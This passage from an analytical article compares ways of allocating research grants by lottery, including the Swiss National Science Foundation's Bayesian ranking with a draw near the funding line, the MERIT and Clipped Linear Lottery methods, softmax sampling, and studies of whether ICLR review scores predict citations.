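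Lotteries make it easy to run a different experiment, which measures how receiving a grant affects a researcher by comparing winners with losers. Both groups have passed the same bar and differ only by chance. The Health Economics Research Centre at the University of Oxford describes such a comparison for the Explorer Grants, covering 88 researchers over an average of 3.8 years, and calls the results inconclusive. Funded researchers published at 0.95 times the rate of unfunded ones, but the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.67 to 1.39. If the effect of having a grant at all is this hard to detect, a small scheme is very unlikely to detect whether drawn projects do slightly worse than ranked ones.

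The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly to gather more data on outcomes. Its evaluation will be much larger, but the Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions* describe the same kind of experiment, on how funding affects researchers' careers. To learn whether ranking would have done better, a funder could ask assessors to score the proposals above the bar, ignore the scores in the draw, and check years later whether the winners with higher scores had achieved more. Neither funder appears to do this, and the New Zealand guidelines rule out scores. An AI model could score the proposals cheaply, but the experiment would then test only that model's judgement.

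### "Why not just use the rank?"

One of the New Zealand respondents raised the main objection to the design, which is that a proposal that barely passes the bar has the same chance as the best one in the pool. If the assessors can tell the two apart, the funder is ignoring useful information.

The Academy replies that every proposal above the bar deserves money. Swain (2022), in *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method...*, wrote that with unlimited resources the Academy would fund them all. Even if true, this doesn't answer the objection, because two proposals can both be worth funding when one is much better. The New Zealand council has a stronger argument, which is that if nobody can predict which transformative idea will succeed, a ranking above the bar would only look precise. Whether anyone can make such predictions is an empirical question, and the Volkswagen figures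 are too few to settle it.

How much the funder could lose by using a draw depends largely on how high the bar is. The losses can be estimated roughly with the assumptions of the earlier 100-proposal example, including a reliability of 0.5. With New Zealand's proportions, where 22 percent of proposals pass and 14 percent win, the winners' average value is 1.12 under top-k selection and 0.95 under an equal draw above the bar. With the British Academy's proportions, where roughly 60 percent pass and 20 percent win, the average falls from 0.99 to 0.46. Less reliable scores would shrink both losses, but the British Academy's draw would still give up more than half of what ranking could achieve.

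When the bar is low, the best proposals also become less likely to be selected as the number of applications grows. With 228 places and 60 percent of proposals passing, the best proposal has a 63 percent chance in a field of 600 and a 35 percent chance in a field of 1,100. Under an accurate ranking, the extra proposals wouldn't affect it unless they were better. The drop would become a serious problem if applicants used AI to write passable proposals in bulk.

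The Academy can probably tolerate the loss because its grants are small and often pay for pilot studies. It has said it has no plans to extend the draw to its other schemes. A funder with larger grants could raise the bar. It could also fund outstanding proposals outright, as ten New Zealand respondents wanted, and so limit the draw to cases near the funding line.

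## The Swiss National Science Foundation: a draw among proposals near the funding line

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, draws lots only among proposals near the funding line. It first tried this in 2019 for Postdoc.Mobility, a fellowship that lets recent PhD graduates work abroad for up to two years. Marco Bieri, a scientific officer at the foundation, explains why in an interview, Trentacosti's *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* (2021). Panels sometimes had to choose between proposals they found virtually impossible to tell apart, and the foundation worried that they would fall back on criteria that were not supposed to count.

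Such a draw needs a rule for which proposals are too close in quality to rank. If the panel decides, it has the same argument about which proposals enter the draw as it had about which to fund. The foundation's data team therefore helped develop a statistical rule, which Heyard, Ott and colleagues describe in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021).

### From votes to a draw

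After a panel discusses a proposal, every member without a conflict of interest scores it. Simple averages of these scores can be misleading because some proposals are scored by fewer members than others. Suppose four members would give each of two equally good proposals a 5, and a fifth, harsher member would give each a 3. Both proposals would average 4.6. If a conflict of interest keeps the harsher member from scoring one of them, that proposal's average rises to 5.0.

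Heyard and colleagues correct for this with a model that treats each score as a sum:

score = average of all scores + proposal's quality + member's leniency + random error

The quality term is positive for a proposal that is better than average. Each member's leniency term varies around a value typical of that member, so a low score from a harsh member counts less against a proposal than the same score from a generous one. Quality, leniency and error all follow bell curves. Fitting the model to the votes gives a range of plausible values for each proposal's quality, which can be used to calculate the probability that any one proposal is better than any other.

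The funder calculates a proposal's expected rank by starting at 1 and adding, for each competitor, the probability that the competitor is better. Suppose proposal A has an 80 percent probability of being better than B and a 90 percent probability of being better than C, while B has a 60 percent probability of being better than C. A's expected rank is then 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, B's is 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, and C's is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5. B and C are almost level in expected rank, whereas an ordinary ranking would space all three proposals equally.

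The funder then goes through four steps:

1. Sort the proposals by expected rank. The expected rank of the last one that the budget covers is the provisional funding line.
2. Give each proposal an interval that contains its true rank with a probability of 50 percent.
3. Fund the proposals whose whole interval is better than the line, and reject those whose whole interval is worse.
4. Draw lots for the remaining places, on equal terms, among the proposals whose intervals include the line. If the budget covers all of them, skip the draw.

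Heyard and colleagues call the 50 percent level "a political choice". They wanted small groups because lotteries are controversial, and wider intervals would cross the funding line more often and enlarge the draw. A proposal whose interval ends just below the funding line doesn't enter the draw, even though it has roughly a one in four chance of truly ranking above the line. The size of the group therefore depends on both how much the panel knows and how much randomness the funder is willing to accept.

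The intervals probably also understate the uncertainty. Panel members vote after hearing the same discussion, and the model treats anything that shifted all their votes in the same direction as part of the proposal's quality. In Pier and colleagues' experiment with NIH-style panels, discussion made scores more similar within each panel but not between panels. A narrow interval may therefore reflect only agreement among the members of one panel.

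### The fellowship call of February 2020

Heyard and colleagues tried the method on the votes from a real Postdoc.Mobility call, in which five panels received 181 applications. Two reviewers first scored each application, and the foundation used the scores to decide which applications to fund, reject or discuss. The panels discussed 79 and could fund 32 of them. The last two columns of the table show what the method would have recommended, which may differ from the foundation's actual awards.

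| Panel | Applications | Discussed | Places | Funded outright | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 23 | 11 | 4 | 4 | none |
| Social sciences | 38 | 18 | 7 | 7 | none |
| Biology | 35 | 18 | 8 | 8 | none |
| Medicine | 35 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 2 places, 4 proposals |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 50 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 2 places, 4 proposals |
| All | 181 | 79 | 32 | 28 | 4 places, 8 proposals |

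In medicine, the proposals ranked sixth to ninth would have entered a draw for the last two places. In the other three panels without a draw, the gap at the funding line was wide enough by the 50 percent standard.

Triage by two reviewers had already decided 102 applications, and the draw would have decided eight. Two reviewers' scores are much less reliable than the votes of a panel with 14 to 29 members, although triage only requires recognising the clearest cases. If triage rejected some good applications, a draw near the funding line would have come too late to help them.

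The model also improves the ranking, which a funder could use without a draw by taking the top *k*. Heyard and colleagues simulated panels of ten members judging 50 proposals whose true ranks they knew. The mean squared error of the ranks was 4.3 with simple averages and 3.7 with the model.

### How the foundation uses the method now

The foundation's Research Council decided to adopt the method in most of its funding schemes in 2022, as Heyard, Ott and colleagues report in *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias in the Ranking*. It later merged its separate procedures into one for nearly all schemes, according to SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*. The foundation still uses the method. Its current guide for applicants, *Evaluation procedure*, includes both the statistical ranking and the draw.

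Panel members now score proposals from 1 to 9, and nobody sees the others' votes until everyone has voted. A separate committee then sets the funding line. This weakens one argument for the draw. Heyard and colleagues expect their method to prevent long discussions of borderline proposals, but once the panel has voted and the model has ranked the proposals, the committee could also avoid discussion by funding the top *k*.

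If the funding line runs through a group of proposals "of exactly the same scientific quality", the committee may draw lots or fund none of them. That phrase overstates what the method can show, because overlapping intervals mean only that the votes do not clearly separate the proposals. One of them could still be much better than the others. The *Unified Evaluation Procedure (UEP)*, an SNSF factsheet for panel members, more accurately states that the foundation draws lots when it cannot clearly distinguish proposals in the ranking and cannot afford them all.

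Bieri told Trentacosti that, for the draw, staff put numbered slips into opaque capsules, pick the capsules one by one from a transparent bowl, and film the process. The foundation tells applicants in the decision letter whether a draw decided their case, so those who lose the draw learn that it would have funded them if it had had more money. Some panel members worried that drawing lots would damage the foundation's reputation, but Bieri says their trust grew with experience.

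Draws are rare. *An almost fair system under stress*, an undated article in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons*, reports that 4.5 percent of the foundation's project applications had been decided by lot by the time it was published. There is no comparable recent figure for the fellowships. SNSF's *Grant summary of call deadline 2026-02-03* (2026) lists 165 awards among 455 evaluated Postdoc.Mobility proposals but does not give the number of draws.

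### Why a funder that trusts its model has no need to draw

The strongest theoretical objection to the draw is that it makes no sense if the model behind it is right. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that a fully Bayesian funder never gains expected value by drawing. Such a funder has a probability for every combination of true quality and review scores, trusts those probabilities, and wants the highest expected value.

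For the proof, suppose the reviews are in. The model gives every set of proposals that the funder could select an expected value, which is what the set would be worth on average given everything the reviews leave uncertain. A lottery selects each set with some probability, so its expected value is a weighted average of theirs and can't be higher than the highest of them. The funder therefore does at least as well by selecting a set with the highest expected value. This is true whatever the reviews are, so a rule that always selects such a set does at least as well overall as any rule with a draw.

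For example, suppose only one proposal can be funded, and the model estimates a 55 percent probability that proposal A is better than proposal B. Funding A then has a 55 percent chance of selecting the better proposal. An equal draw has a 50 percent chance, because it is equally likely to pick either one. The argument does not depend on how uncertain the funder is. At 51 percent, A is still the better choice, and at exactly 50 percent the two methods are equally likely to select the better proposal.

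The proof also covers funders that care about more than average quality. A funder that wants a varied set of projects can count variety as part of a set's value and then select the best set without a draw. That weakens the case for using chance to broaden alignment research, at least for a funder that can describe the breadth it wants. A funder can also correct for known reviewer biases in the model, which is better than drawing lots to dilute them. For example, Heyard and colleagues cite an analysis of 38,250 reviews for the foundation in which male reviewers and reviewers from outside Switzerland gave higher scores.

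The proof does not cover benefits of the draw itself, such as applicants' trust in the process or willingness to submit riskier ideas. It is also limited to a single round of decisions, so it leaves out exploration as a reason to draw.

The Swiss foundation probably loses little by drawing lots. Goldberg and colleagues applied its rule to 353 project proposals from an April 2020 call with a success rate of 30 percent. Their percentages imply that 99 proposals would have won outright and 13 would have drawn lots for seven places. In simulations with strict and lenient reviewers, the Swiss draw found about as many of the best proposals as a ranking from the same model without a draw. Ranking by simple averages did much worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting for reviewers' strictness, and the draw made little difference.

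### MERIT: when the funder trusts only the intervals

A funder may not have a probability model it trusts. Goldberg and colleagues point out that models of reviewer error have often performed poorly in practice, and that funders rarely learn the true quality of proposals, so they can't check their models. Review scales are also arbitrary, so an increase from 6 to 7 may not represent the same gain in value as an increase from 8 to 9.

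Their alternative assumes only that the funder can give each proposal an interval of plausible quality. The interval might run from the lowest reviewer score to the highest, or cover the estimates from several plausible statistical models. A funder that uses several AI evaluators could take the range of their scores. If one proposal's interval lies entirely above another's, the funder treats it as better. If the intervals overlap, the funder makes no assumption about which is better and assigns no probability to either being better. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

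The method, MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-*k*), sets each proposal's chance of selection to maximize the expected number of true top-*k* proposals selected under the worst ranking compatible with the intervals.

Suppose two overlapping proposals, A and B, compete for one place. If the funder selects A outright, the worst case is that B is better, and the funder has selected none of the top proposals. If the funder instead draws lots, giving A the place with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*, the expected number of top proposals selected is *p* if A is better and 1 − *p* if B is better. The worst case is the smaller of these, which is largest when *p* is one half. An equal draw therefore raises the worst case from 0 to 0.5.

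With more proposals, the best chances of funding often differ from one proposal to another, and the funder needs a computer to find them. Goldberg and colleagues' program took less than five minutes on a laptop for more than 11,000 papers. MERIT also never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose interval lies entirely above the funded one's, which can happen in an equal draw among all proposals above a quality bar.

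MERIT is consistent with the earlier proof because it has a different goal, which is to do well in the worst case. The worst case is the ranking that an opponent would choose to hurt the funder most, after seeing the funder's odds but before the draw. Randomizing helps against such an opponent, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. But the true quality of research proposals does not respond to the funder's odds, so the guarantee is only worthwhile if the funder fears that its evaluator is systematically wrong about close calls.

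Suppose an AI evaluator slightly prefers one proposal in each of 100 overlapping pairs, and the funder can fund one proposal per pair. If the funder follows those preferences, it selects the better proposal in each pair the evaluator judges correctly. Equal draws would select about 50 of the better proposals, however accurate the evaluator is. So draws do better only if the evaluator is right about fewer than half of the pairs. Random errors alone would not push its accuracy that low, but a strong bias against unfamiliar ideas could. A funder would want some evidence of such a bias before switching to draws, because an evaluator that is right even 55 percent of the time does better than they do.

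MERIT also leaves out information that most funders would want to use. Suppose one proposal has an interval from 0 to 1 with a best estimate of 0.5, and another has an interval from 0.1 to 0.2 with a best estimate of 0.15. Because the intervals overlap, MERIT gives each a 50 percent chance when there is one place, although most people would bet on the first. The Swiss rule selects the first outright, but it treats the mirror image of this case differently. If the second proposal's interval instead runs from 0.8 to 0.9, with a best estimate of 0.85, the second looks better by the same margin. Yet the Swiss rule holds an equal draw, because it puts the line at the higher estimate, 0.85, which falls within the first proposal's interval.

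On real grant and conference reviews, MERIT's worst-case share of top proposals was up to 19 percentage points higher than the Swiss rule's. This is expected, since MERIT maximizes that share. More encouragingly, MERIT did about as well as the other model-based methods in simulated reviews with strict and lenient reviewers. The number of proposals in its draw depends on the intervals. Only about 12 of the 353 Swiss proposals would enter the draw. For ICLR submissions, whose intervals are wider, 24 to 34 percent would enter, depending on how the funder constructs the intervals.

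### How far one reviewer can move the odds

Under both the Swiss rule and MERIT, small changes in the scores can sharply change a proposal's chance of winning. Goldberg and colleagues measured this in their 2026 paper on smooth lotteries. Using real reviews, they searched for the one-point change in one reviewer's score that shifted the odds most. The table shows how much a single proposal's chance moved in these worst cases, when 10 percent of the candidates could win.

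| Reviews | MERIT | Swiss rule |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted papers | 31 points | 53 points |
| NeurIPS 2024, accepted papers | 32 points | 63 points |
| SNSF, April 2020 | 47 points | 92 points |

The 92 points do not describe what applicants to the Swiss foundation face, because Goldberg and colleagues constructed the intervals by leaving out one reviewer at a time instead of using the foundation's model, and because the foundation funds closer to 30 percent of these proposals. When they set the share of winning proposals at 33 percent, the figure for the Swiss rule fell to 52 points and the figure for MERIT rose to 57.

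Top-*k* selection is even more abrupt for an individual applicant, because one point can move a proposal's chance of funding from 0 to 100 percent. But under top-*k*, changing one proposal's score can replace at most one winner. On the Swiss data, the worst one-point change under the Swiss rule shifted funding chances that added up to nearly two places. This can happen because the change may also move the funding line, which brings other proposals into the draw or takes them out.

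In an extreme example from Goldberg and colleagues' 2025 paper, ten proposals compete for three places. Three have intervals from 0 to 2 and best estimates of 1, and the other seven have intervals from 0 to 0.99. Under the Swiss rule, the line is at 1, none of the seven reach it, and the three leaders win. If one leader's best estimate falls to 0.99, so does the line. All ten intervals now include it, so all ten proposals enter an equal draw, and each leader's chance drops from 100 percent to 30 percent. MERIT cannot switch between certain wins for the leaders and an equal draw among all proposals after so small a change, except when there is only one place or only one loser.

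A larger budget can also lower an applicant's chance of funding. With the foundation's real scores, some proposals had a 75 percent chance of winning when there were 89 places but a 52 percent chance when there were 90, because the extra place moved the funding line and brought more proposals into the draw. MERIT has the same defect, and Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule can always avoid it and also achieve the best possible worst-case result.

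These results should concern a funder that adopts a draw to make small score differences matter less, especially if an AI model does the scoring. The model's scores can change from one run to the next, and applicants can test small wording changes on a similar model before they submit.

### The Clipped Linear Lottery

The Clipped Linear Lottery avoids these jumps because a proposal's chance, *wu* + *b* cut off at 0 and 1, rises gradually with its score *u*. In Goldberg and colleagues' example, four proposals with scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 compete for two places. With a slope *w* of 2, *b* has to be −0.6 for the chances to add up to two:

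- 2 × 0.3 − 0.6 = 0
- 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2
- 2 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8
- 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which the rule cuts off at 1

The best proposal is certain to win, and the two in the middle compete for the other place at odds of four to one.

If a reviewer raises the score of the second proposal from 0.4 to 0.45, *b* has to fall to −0.65 to keep the total at two. The second proposal's chance rises from 20 to 25 percent, the third's falls from 80 to 75, and nothing else changes. In general, changing one proposal's score changes its chance by at most *w* times as much. With three reviewers, a scale from 1 to 10 and a slope of 2, one point from one reviewer moves a proposal's chance by at most about 7 percentage points.

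Smoothness lowers the expected total score, because proposals with lower scores sometimes win. The table shows the same four proposals' chances at different slopes, and how much expected score the funder loses compared with top-*k* selection, which would fund the proposals scoring 0.7 and 0.9, for a total of 1.6.

| Slope | Score 0.3 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.9 | Expected total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
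| 0 (equal draw) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 22.5% | 32.5% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 1.38 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 1.54 | 0.06 |
| 3.4 or more | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.60 | 0 |

Goldberg and colleagues prove that with *k* places and *n* proposals, the loss is at most *k*(1 − *k*/*n*)/(4*w*). For two places, four proposals and a slope of 2, the limit is 0.125, about twice the actual loss. Halving the slope makes the odds twice as smooth but doubles the limit. They also show that when 10 percent of proposals win and the slope is at least about one half, no equally smooth rule based on average scores can reduce the worst-case loss by more than 10 percent.

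The right slope depends on how spread out the scores are. Every proposal whose score falls in a band of width 1/*w* enters the draw, so with a slope of 2 the band covers half of the scale. That is reasonable for the four scores in the example, but accepted papers at ICLR and NeurIPS mostly have average scores between about 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A slope of 2 would probably put most of them in the draw. A funder whose evaluator gives all proposals similar scores needs a steeper slope, which also gives each individual score more influence.

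If a new version of the AI evaluator raises every score by the same amount, *b* falls to compensate and the odds stay the same. The rule reduces the effect of a bias against certain proposals but doesn't remove it. With a slope of 2, an unfair deduction of 0.1 lowers a proposal's chance of funding by at most 20 percentage points, while under top-*k* it could keep the proposal from being funded at all. The proof about Bayesian funders also still applies. If the scores are the funder's best estimates of value, the loss in the table is real, and the rule has to bring some other benefit to justify it, such as less arguing over small differences or greater trust. Goldberg and colleagues did not study whether smooth odds have these effects on reviewers or applicants.

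Smooth odds can also conflict with the principle that a clearly better proposal should never lose to a worse one. In the example, the proposal scoring 0.4 is selected instead of the one scoring 0.7 in one draw out of five, which may be hard to defend if the funder is confident that the higher-scoring proposal is better. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that a funder could call a proposal clearly better only when its score is more than 1/*w* higher, because the rule never selects the weaker of two proposals that far apart while rejecting the stronger. Alternatively, the funder could rule out such losses and accept less smooth odds.

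### Softmax sampling

Softmax is the standard way to turn a model's scores into random choices, and language models normally use it to pick their next word. The funder fills the first place by drawing one proposal, with each proposal's chance proportional to exp(score/temperature), then removes the winner and repeats the draw for the next place. As the temperature rises, the result moves from nearly top-*k* to nearly an equal draw.

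Softmax odds also change smoothly, so the two rules can be compared at the same level of guaranteed smoothness. In the example with four proposals, a softmax temperature of about 0.18 matches a slope of 2. Softmax then gives the proposals chances of about 10, 16, 78 and 96 percent, and its expected loss is about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the Clipped Linear Lottery. The loss is higher because softmax never sets a chance to exactly 0 or 100 percent, so the weakest proposal still has about a 10 percent chance of being funded and the strongest has about a 4 percent chance of being rejected.

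Goldberg and colleagues compared softmax with the Clipped Linear Lottery on the conference reviews, the Swiss reviews and a set of artificial scores. Softmax lost more at every level of smoothness they tried. Their theoretical limit on the loss from softmax also grows slowly with the number of candidates.

The difference can be large at triage, where a few strong proposals compete with many weak ones. Suppose there are 10 places and 800 applications, of which 10 have a score of 0.9 and the other 790 have 0.3. At the same temperature of 0.18, a strong application is about 26 times as likely as a weak one to be drawn first. But there are 79 times as many weak ones, so the chance that one of them is drawn first is about 75 percent, and on average they take more than seven of the ten places. The Clipped Linear Lottery with a slope of 2 selects all ten strong applications. A lower temperature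 would reduce the problem, but then a small change in one score would again cause a large change in the odds.

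## ICLR's rejected papers: whether chance finds what reviewers miss

The worked examples so far compared selection rules by the average value of the funded projects and assumed that values follow a bell curve. The value of research may not be distributed that way. If a few projects produce most of the benefit, a rule that reliably picks decent projects can still do badly because it misses the exceptional ones. The argument for a lottery here is that it could fund some of the exceptional projects reviewers miss, and so lead to better research, which most other arguments for a lottery don't claim.

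Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* traces the argument to a disagreement between two philosophers of science. Michael Polanyi defended peer review because it keeps out implausible projects, even though it occasionally rejects a brilliant one. Donald Gillies thinks losing rare original work does far more harm than funding some projects that lead nowhere, and recommends choosing projects at random.

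Suppose 1,000 proposals compete for 100 places, and ten of them would lead to breakthroughs worth 500 each. The other proposals are worth 1 on average, but the ones reviewers pick average 2. If the reviewers are so cautious that none of the ten reaches the top 100, ranking yields a total value of 200. A draw among all 1,000 would fund one of the ten on average, for a total value of about 600, but it would fund none of them in about one round out of three.

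However, the argument assumes that reviewers are worse than chance at spotting breakthroughs, which is a stronger claim than that they miss most of them. An equal draw gives every breakthrough a 10 percent chance, so it funds one of the ten on average, and ranking does better if reviewers place even two in the top 100. A small draw also finds very little. If reviewers fill 80 places and a draw among the remaining proposals fills 20, the draw funds a breakthrough in about one round out of five.

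### A modified lottery

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a "modified lottery" for the NIH, with equal odds for all applications above a quality bar. If the budget covers 10 percent of applications, the pool might contain the top 20 to 30 percent, giving each a chance of between one in three and one in two. Losing applications would enter the next draw four months later, with a limit of one per researcher. Valdivia would build on this proposal by adding a separate fund for projects that a full panel quickly agrees are outstanding, and by doubling a finalist's odds after each loss.

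Fang and Casadevall give two reasons why the present system probably misses important work. When few applications can win, one hostile reviewer is often enough to get a proposal rejected, so applicants and reviewers become cautious. Breakthroughs are also hard to foresee. Very few professional investors consistently beat the stock market, which is why many people buy an index fund. Fang and Casadevall think research funders should spread their money in the same way.

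But an index fund buys the whole market, while their lottery draws only from proposals that reviewers like. In the example, if all ten breakthroughs rank below 300th, the modified lottery funds none of them. It helps only if reviewers rate bold proposals as good but slightly below safer ones. To include proposals that reviewers dislike, the lottery would need a much lower bar, and it would then fund more weak work. Fang and Casadevall say the primary advantage is fairness, because the lottery reduces bias.

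### Avin's landscape

Avin used a computer simulation to compare ways of funding a research field over 50 years. The simulation represents the field as a square grid, where each cell is a possible project and neighbouring cells are similar projects. Each cell's height represents how significant the project's result would be. The program places hills at random, so significant projects occur in clusters.

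Researchers start at random positions and receive grants lasting two to seven years. When a grant ends, the program adds the height of the researcher's cell to the field's total. The researcher then applies to work on the highest neighbouring cell, competing with newcomers placed at random. Candidates who lose leave the field.

The main comparison is between four funding rules:

- An ideal funder knows the height of every cell and picks the highest candidates.
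- Peer review picks the highest candidates within two cells of past or present projects. It can't fund anything further away.
- A lottery gives every candidate the same chance.
- A mixed rule fills half the places by peer review and half by a lottery among the projects that peer review can't consider. Avin calls this "triage", although it is not a first sorting.

Heights change as the field develops. A finished project's cell drops to zero, since nobody can make the same discovery twice. In some runs, a major discovery also lowers the cells around it and creates a new hill somewhere else.

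On grids of 100 by 100 cells or more, the lottery produced much more significant research than peer review. Peer review kept researchers near hills they had already climbed, while the lottery put some on unvisited hills. With all the changes in height switched on, the lottery and the mixed rule did about as well as the ideal funder on large grids. The ideal funder knows only a project's current value, which can fall before the grant ends.

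The result depends on how far from known work reviewers can judge projects. The lottery beat peer review when that distance was two or three cells, and the mixed rule kept an advantage even at four or five. Avin bases the short range on a study in which reviewers' scores fell sharply once more than 70 percent of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature. But real reviewers only give such proposals lower scores, while the simulated ones can never fund them. The simulation shows how much damage such a blind spot could do, but it assumes the blind spot the argument depends on and gives no evidence that real reviewers have one.

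### Where new ideas come from

The lottery also benefits because newcomers are placed at random and so constantly bring in ideas from all over the grid. Sakamoto (2023) points out in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* that most new researchers train in existing laboratories and start with similar projects. Sakamoto built a related simulation in which the share of newcomers from other fields can vary. Part of the budget goes to the researchers with the best recent results. The rest either goes to five lottery winners or is split equally among all 20 researchers.

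When every newcomer came from another field, the best policy combined competition with either the lottery or equal funding, and it hardly mattered which. When none did, the field discovered more as the funder moved more of the budget from the lottery to competition. Equal funding still helped, because a researcher far from any hill needs steady support to reach one, and in this simulation researchers leave if they go two rounds without doing any research. Equal funding clearly beat the lottery when fewer than about a fifth of newcomers came from other fields, and the two did about equally well above that.

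The simulation makes equal funding look better than it would in many real programmes, because it assumes that a tenth of a grant buys a tenth of the research. A funder with 800 applications can't usefully divide its budget into 800 parts. But Sakamoto's point about newcomers matters for any lottery, since a draw can only fund ideas that someone submits. If most applicants come from a few research groups, or develop their proposals with the same AI model, a draw among them may add little variety.

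### Whether review scores predict results

Simulations can't show how well real reviewers recognise important work. The evidence from grants is mixed. An analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants found that those with better review scores tended to be more productive. Fang, Casadevall and a colleague reanalysed the grants with scores in the top fifth and found that, within this group, scores predicted productivity barely better than chance. Both findings can be true if reviewers can tell good proposals from weak ones but can't rank the good ones.

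Wang's paper on rejected conference submissions reviews this literature and describes a study of 6,873 grants from one NIH institute. The grants' review scores barely predicted which ones would lead to a paper in the top tenth by citations. Nearly all such studies are limited because they cover only funded projects. In one exception, a US economic stimulus law let the same institute fund 165 proposals below its usual funding line. They produced about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 proposals above the line.

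Conference papers make a better test because many rejected ones appear elsewhere. *ReviewGuard* (2026) mentions a rejected paper that had an average reviewer score of 5.25 and later received 1,618 citations, but cautions that such examples don't prove the reviews wrong. The examples also don't show how often a random draw would have selected such a paper.

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,527 submissions to ICML, another large machine-learning conference, for 16 months. Of the 22 with more than 150 citations, the conference had accepted 15 and rejected seven. A random draw that accepted 31 percent of papers, ICLR's average rate, would have accepted about seven of the 22. The comparison somewhat overstates the reviewers' skill, because acceptance attracts citations and accepted papers are probably easier to trace. Even so, it doesn't suggest that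 the reviewers were worse than chance at finding the most cited papers.

Su and colleagues also found that asking authors with several submissions to rank them was an easy way to get extra information. Of the 22 highly cited papers, 17 had been the first choice of at least one author. Among each author's accepted papers, the first choice averaged 27 citations and the last choice 14. Splitting the papers by final review score instead gave averages of 26 and 18. A funder could ask applicants to rank their own proposals before resorting to chance, though they might answer less honestly if money depended on it.

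*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026), which covers 36,113 ICLR submissions, reports the most pessimistic result. It estimates how disruptive each paper was by comparing the research the paper built on with the research that later built on the paper. Among accepted papers, review scores had essentially no correlation with disruptiveness. Of the rejected papers that Huang could trace, 1.1 percent were in the top 1 percent for disruptiveness, compared with 0.8 percent of accepted papers. On this measure, a random draw would have done about as well as the reviewers. But the measure puts one winner of ICLR's Best Paper award at the 8th percentile, so it can't be a reliable guide to importance.

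AI evaluators may be worse than human ones at this task. Huang had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rate each paper's potential for disruption from its title and abstract. The model rated a randomly chosen paper from the 2 percent that other ICLR papers cited most above a randomly chosen paper from the rest only about 42 percent of the time. A funder that selected the papers this model rated highest would probably have found fewer of the highly cited ones than a lottery would.

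That is when the argument from rare successes works. The model was weak by current standards, was given very little of each paper, and wasn't asked to predict citations. A funder could run the same check on its own evaluator, but a newer model's training data may already show which old papers became famous.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) tested five ways of scoring ICLR papers with AI, also using older models. Human scores tracked citations better than any of them. However, when the model scored papers in groups of five, its scores still predicted citations after accounting for the human scores. An AI evaluator's scores may therefore contain information that a human panel's scores don't, even if the AI would be a poor replacement for the panel.

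### Golden tickets

Some funders use golden tickets instead of a lottery to try to rescue unusual proposals. A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given each reviewer one per round since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of golden tickets in its budget request for 2027.

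Supporters of golden tickets argue that averaging reviewers' scores hides useful information. Suppose one proposal gets scores of 8, 4, 3 and 3, and another gets 5, 5, 4 and 4. Both average 4.5, but supporters would prefer the first because the reviewer who gave it an 8 may have seen something the others missed. Such cases are common. In data from one Swiss National Science Foundation call, Wang found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one vote above the funding line.

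Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020 because of its unusual scoring scale. The test asks what would have happened if the conference had offered a few extra places each year, and compares five ways of filling them:

- the highest panel mean
- the highest single score
- the largest variance in scores, whether the odd one out is high or low
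- the strongest minority support, meaning the largest gap between the top two scores after adjusting for the panel mean and the number of reviewers
- an equal draw among all the rejected papers

The outcome is a paper's citation percentile among all submissions from the same year, measured after about two years. The table shows how many percentile points each rule gained over the draw. The budget is the number of extra places as a share of the papers accepted that year.

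| Rule | 1% budget | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.0 | +6.6 |
| Highest score | +9.2 | +8.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 |
| Score variance | +0.7 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| Minority support | +3.8 | +1.5 | −2.5 | −1.1 |

The panel mean and the highest score clearly beat the draw at every budget, while the other two rules never did. At the 10 percent budget (686 extra places over the whole period), the panel mean beat minority support by 7.75 points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.35 to 11.09.

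At that budget, minority support was also equivalent to a random draw, meaning that any difference was probably smaller than 5 points either way. This result is less firm because it doesn't hold at the 5 percent budget or with a 3-point margin, and Wang chose the 5-point margin after seeing preliminary results.

The highest score seems to do well only because papers with one very high score tend to have a high panel mean too. The highest score's advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for that mean. A separate comparison used 698 pairs of papers with the same year, number of reviewers and panel mean. In each pair, only one paper had a score above the level that usually led to acceptance. These papers did no better than their partners (a difference of 0.17 points).

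A funder with money for a few more projects should therefore fund the runners-up first, as *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* suggests. A funder with several AI evaluators should probably also pick the runners-up by average score rather than let any one evaluator advance a proposal, because the ICLR data give no reason to expect the second method to work better.

Real golden tickets could still do better than the simulated ones. A reviewer with a single ticket has to decide which proposal deserves it most, and may know things they can't express in a score. The ICLR reviewers only gave scores, and some may have changed them after discussion. Wang suggests testing the idea on Villum Fonden's records, which show how reviewers used their votes.

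### What an average percentile can miss

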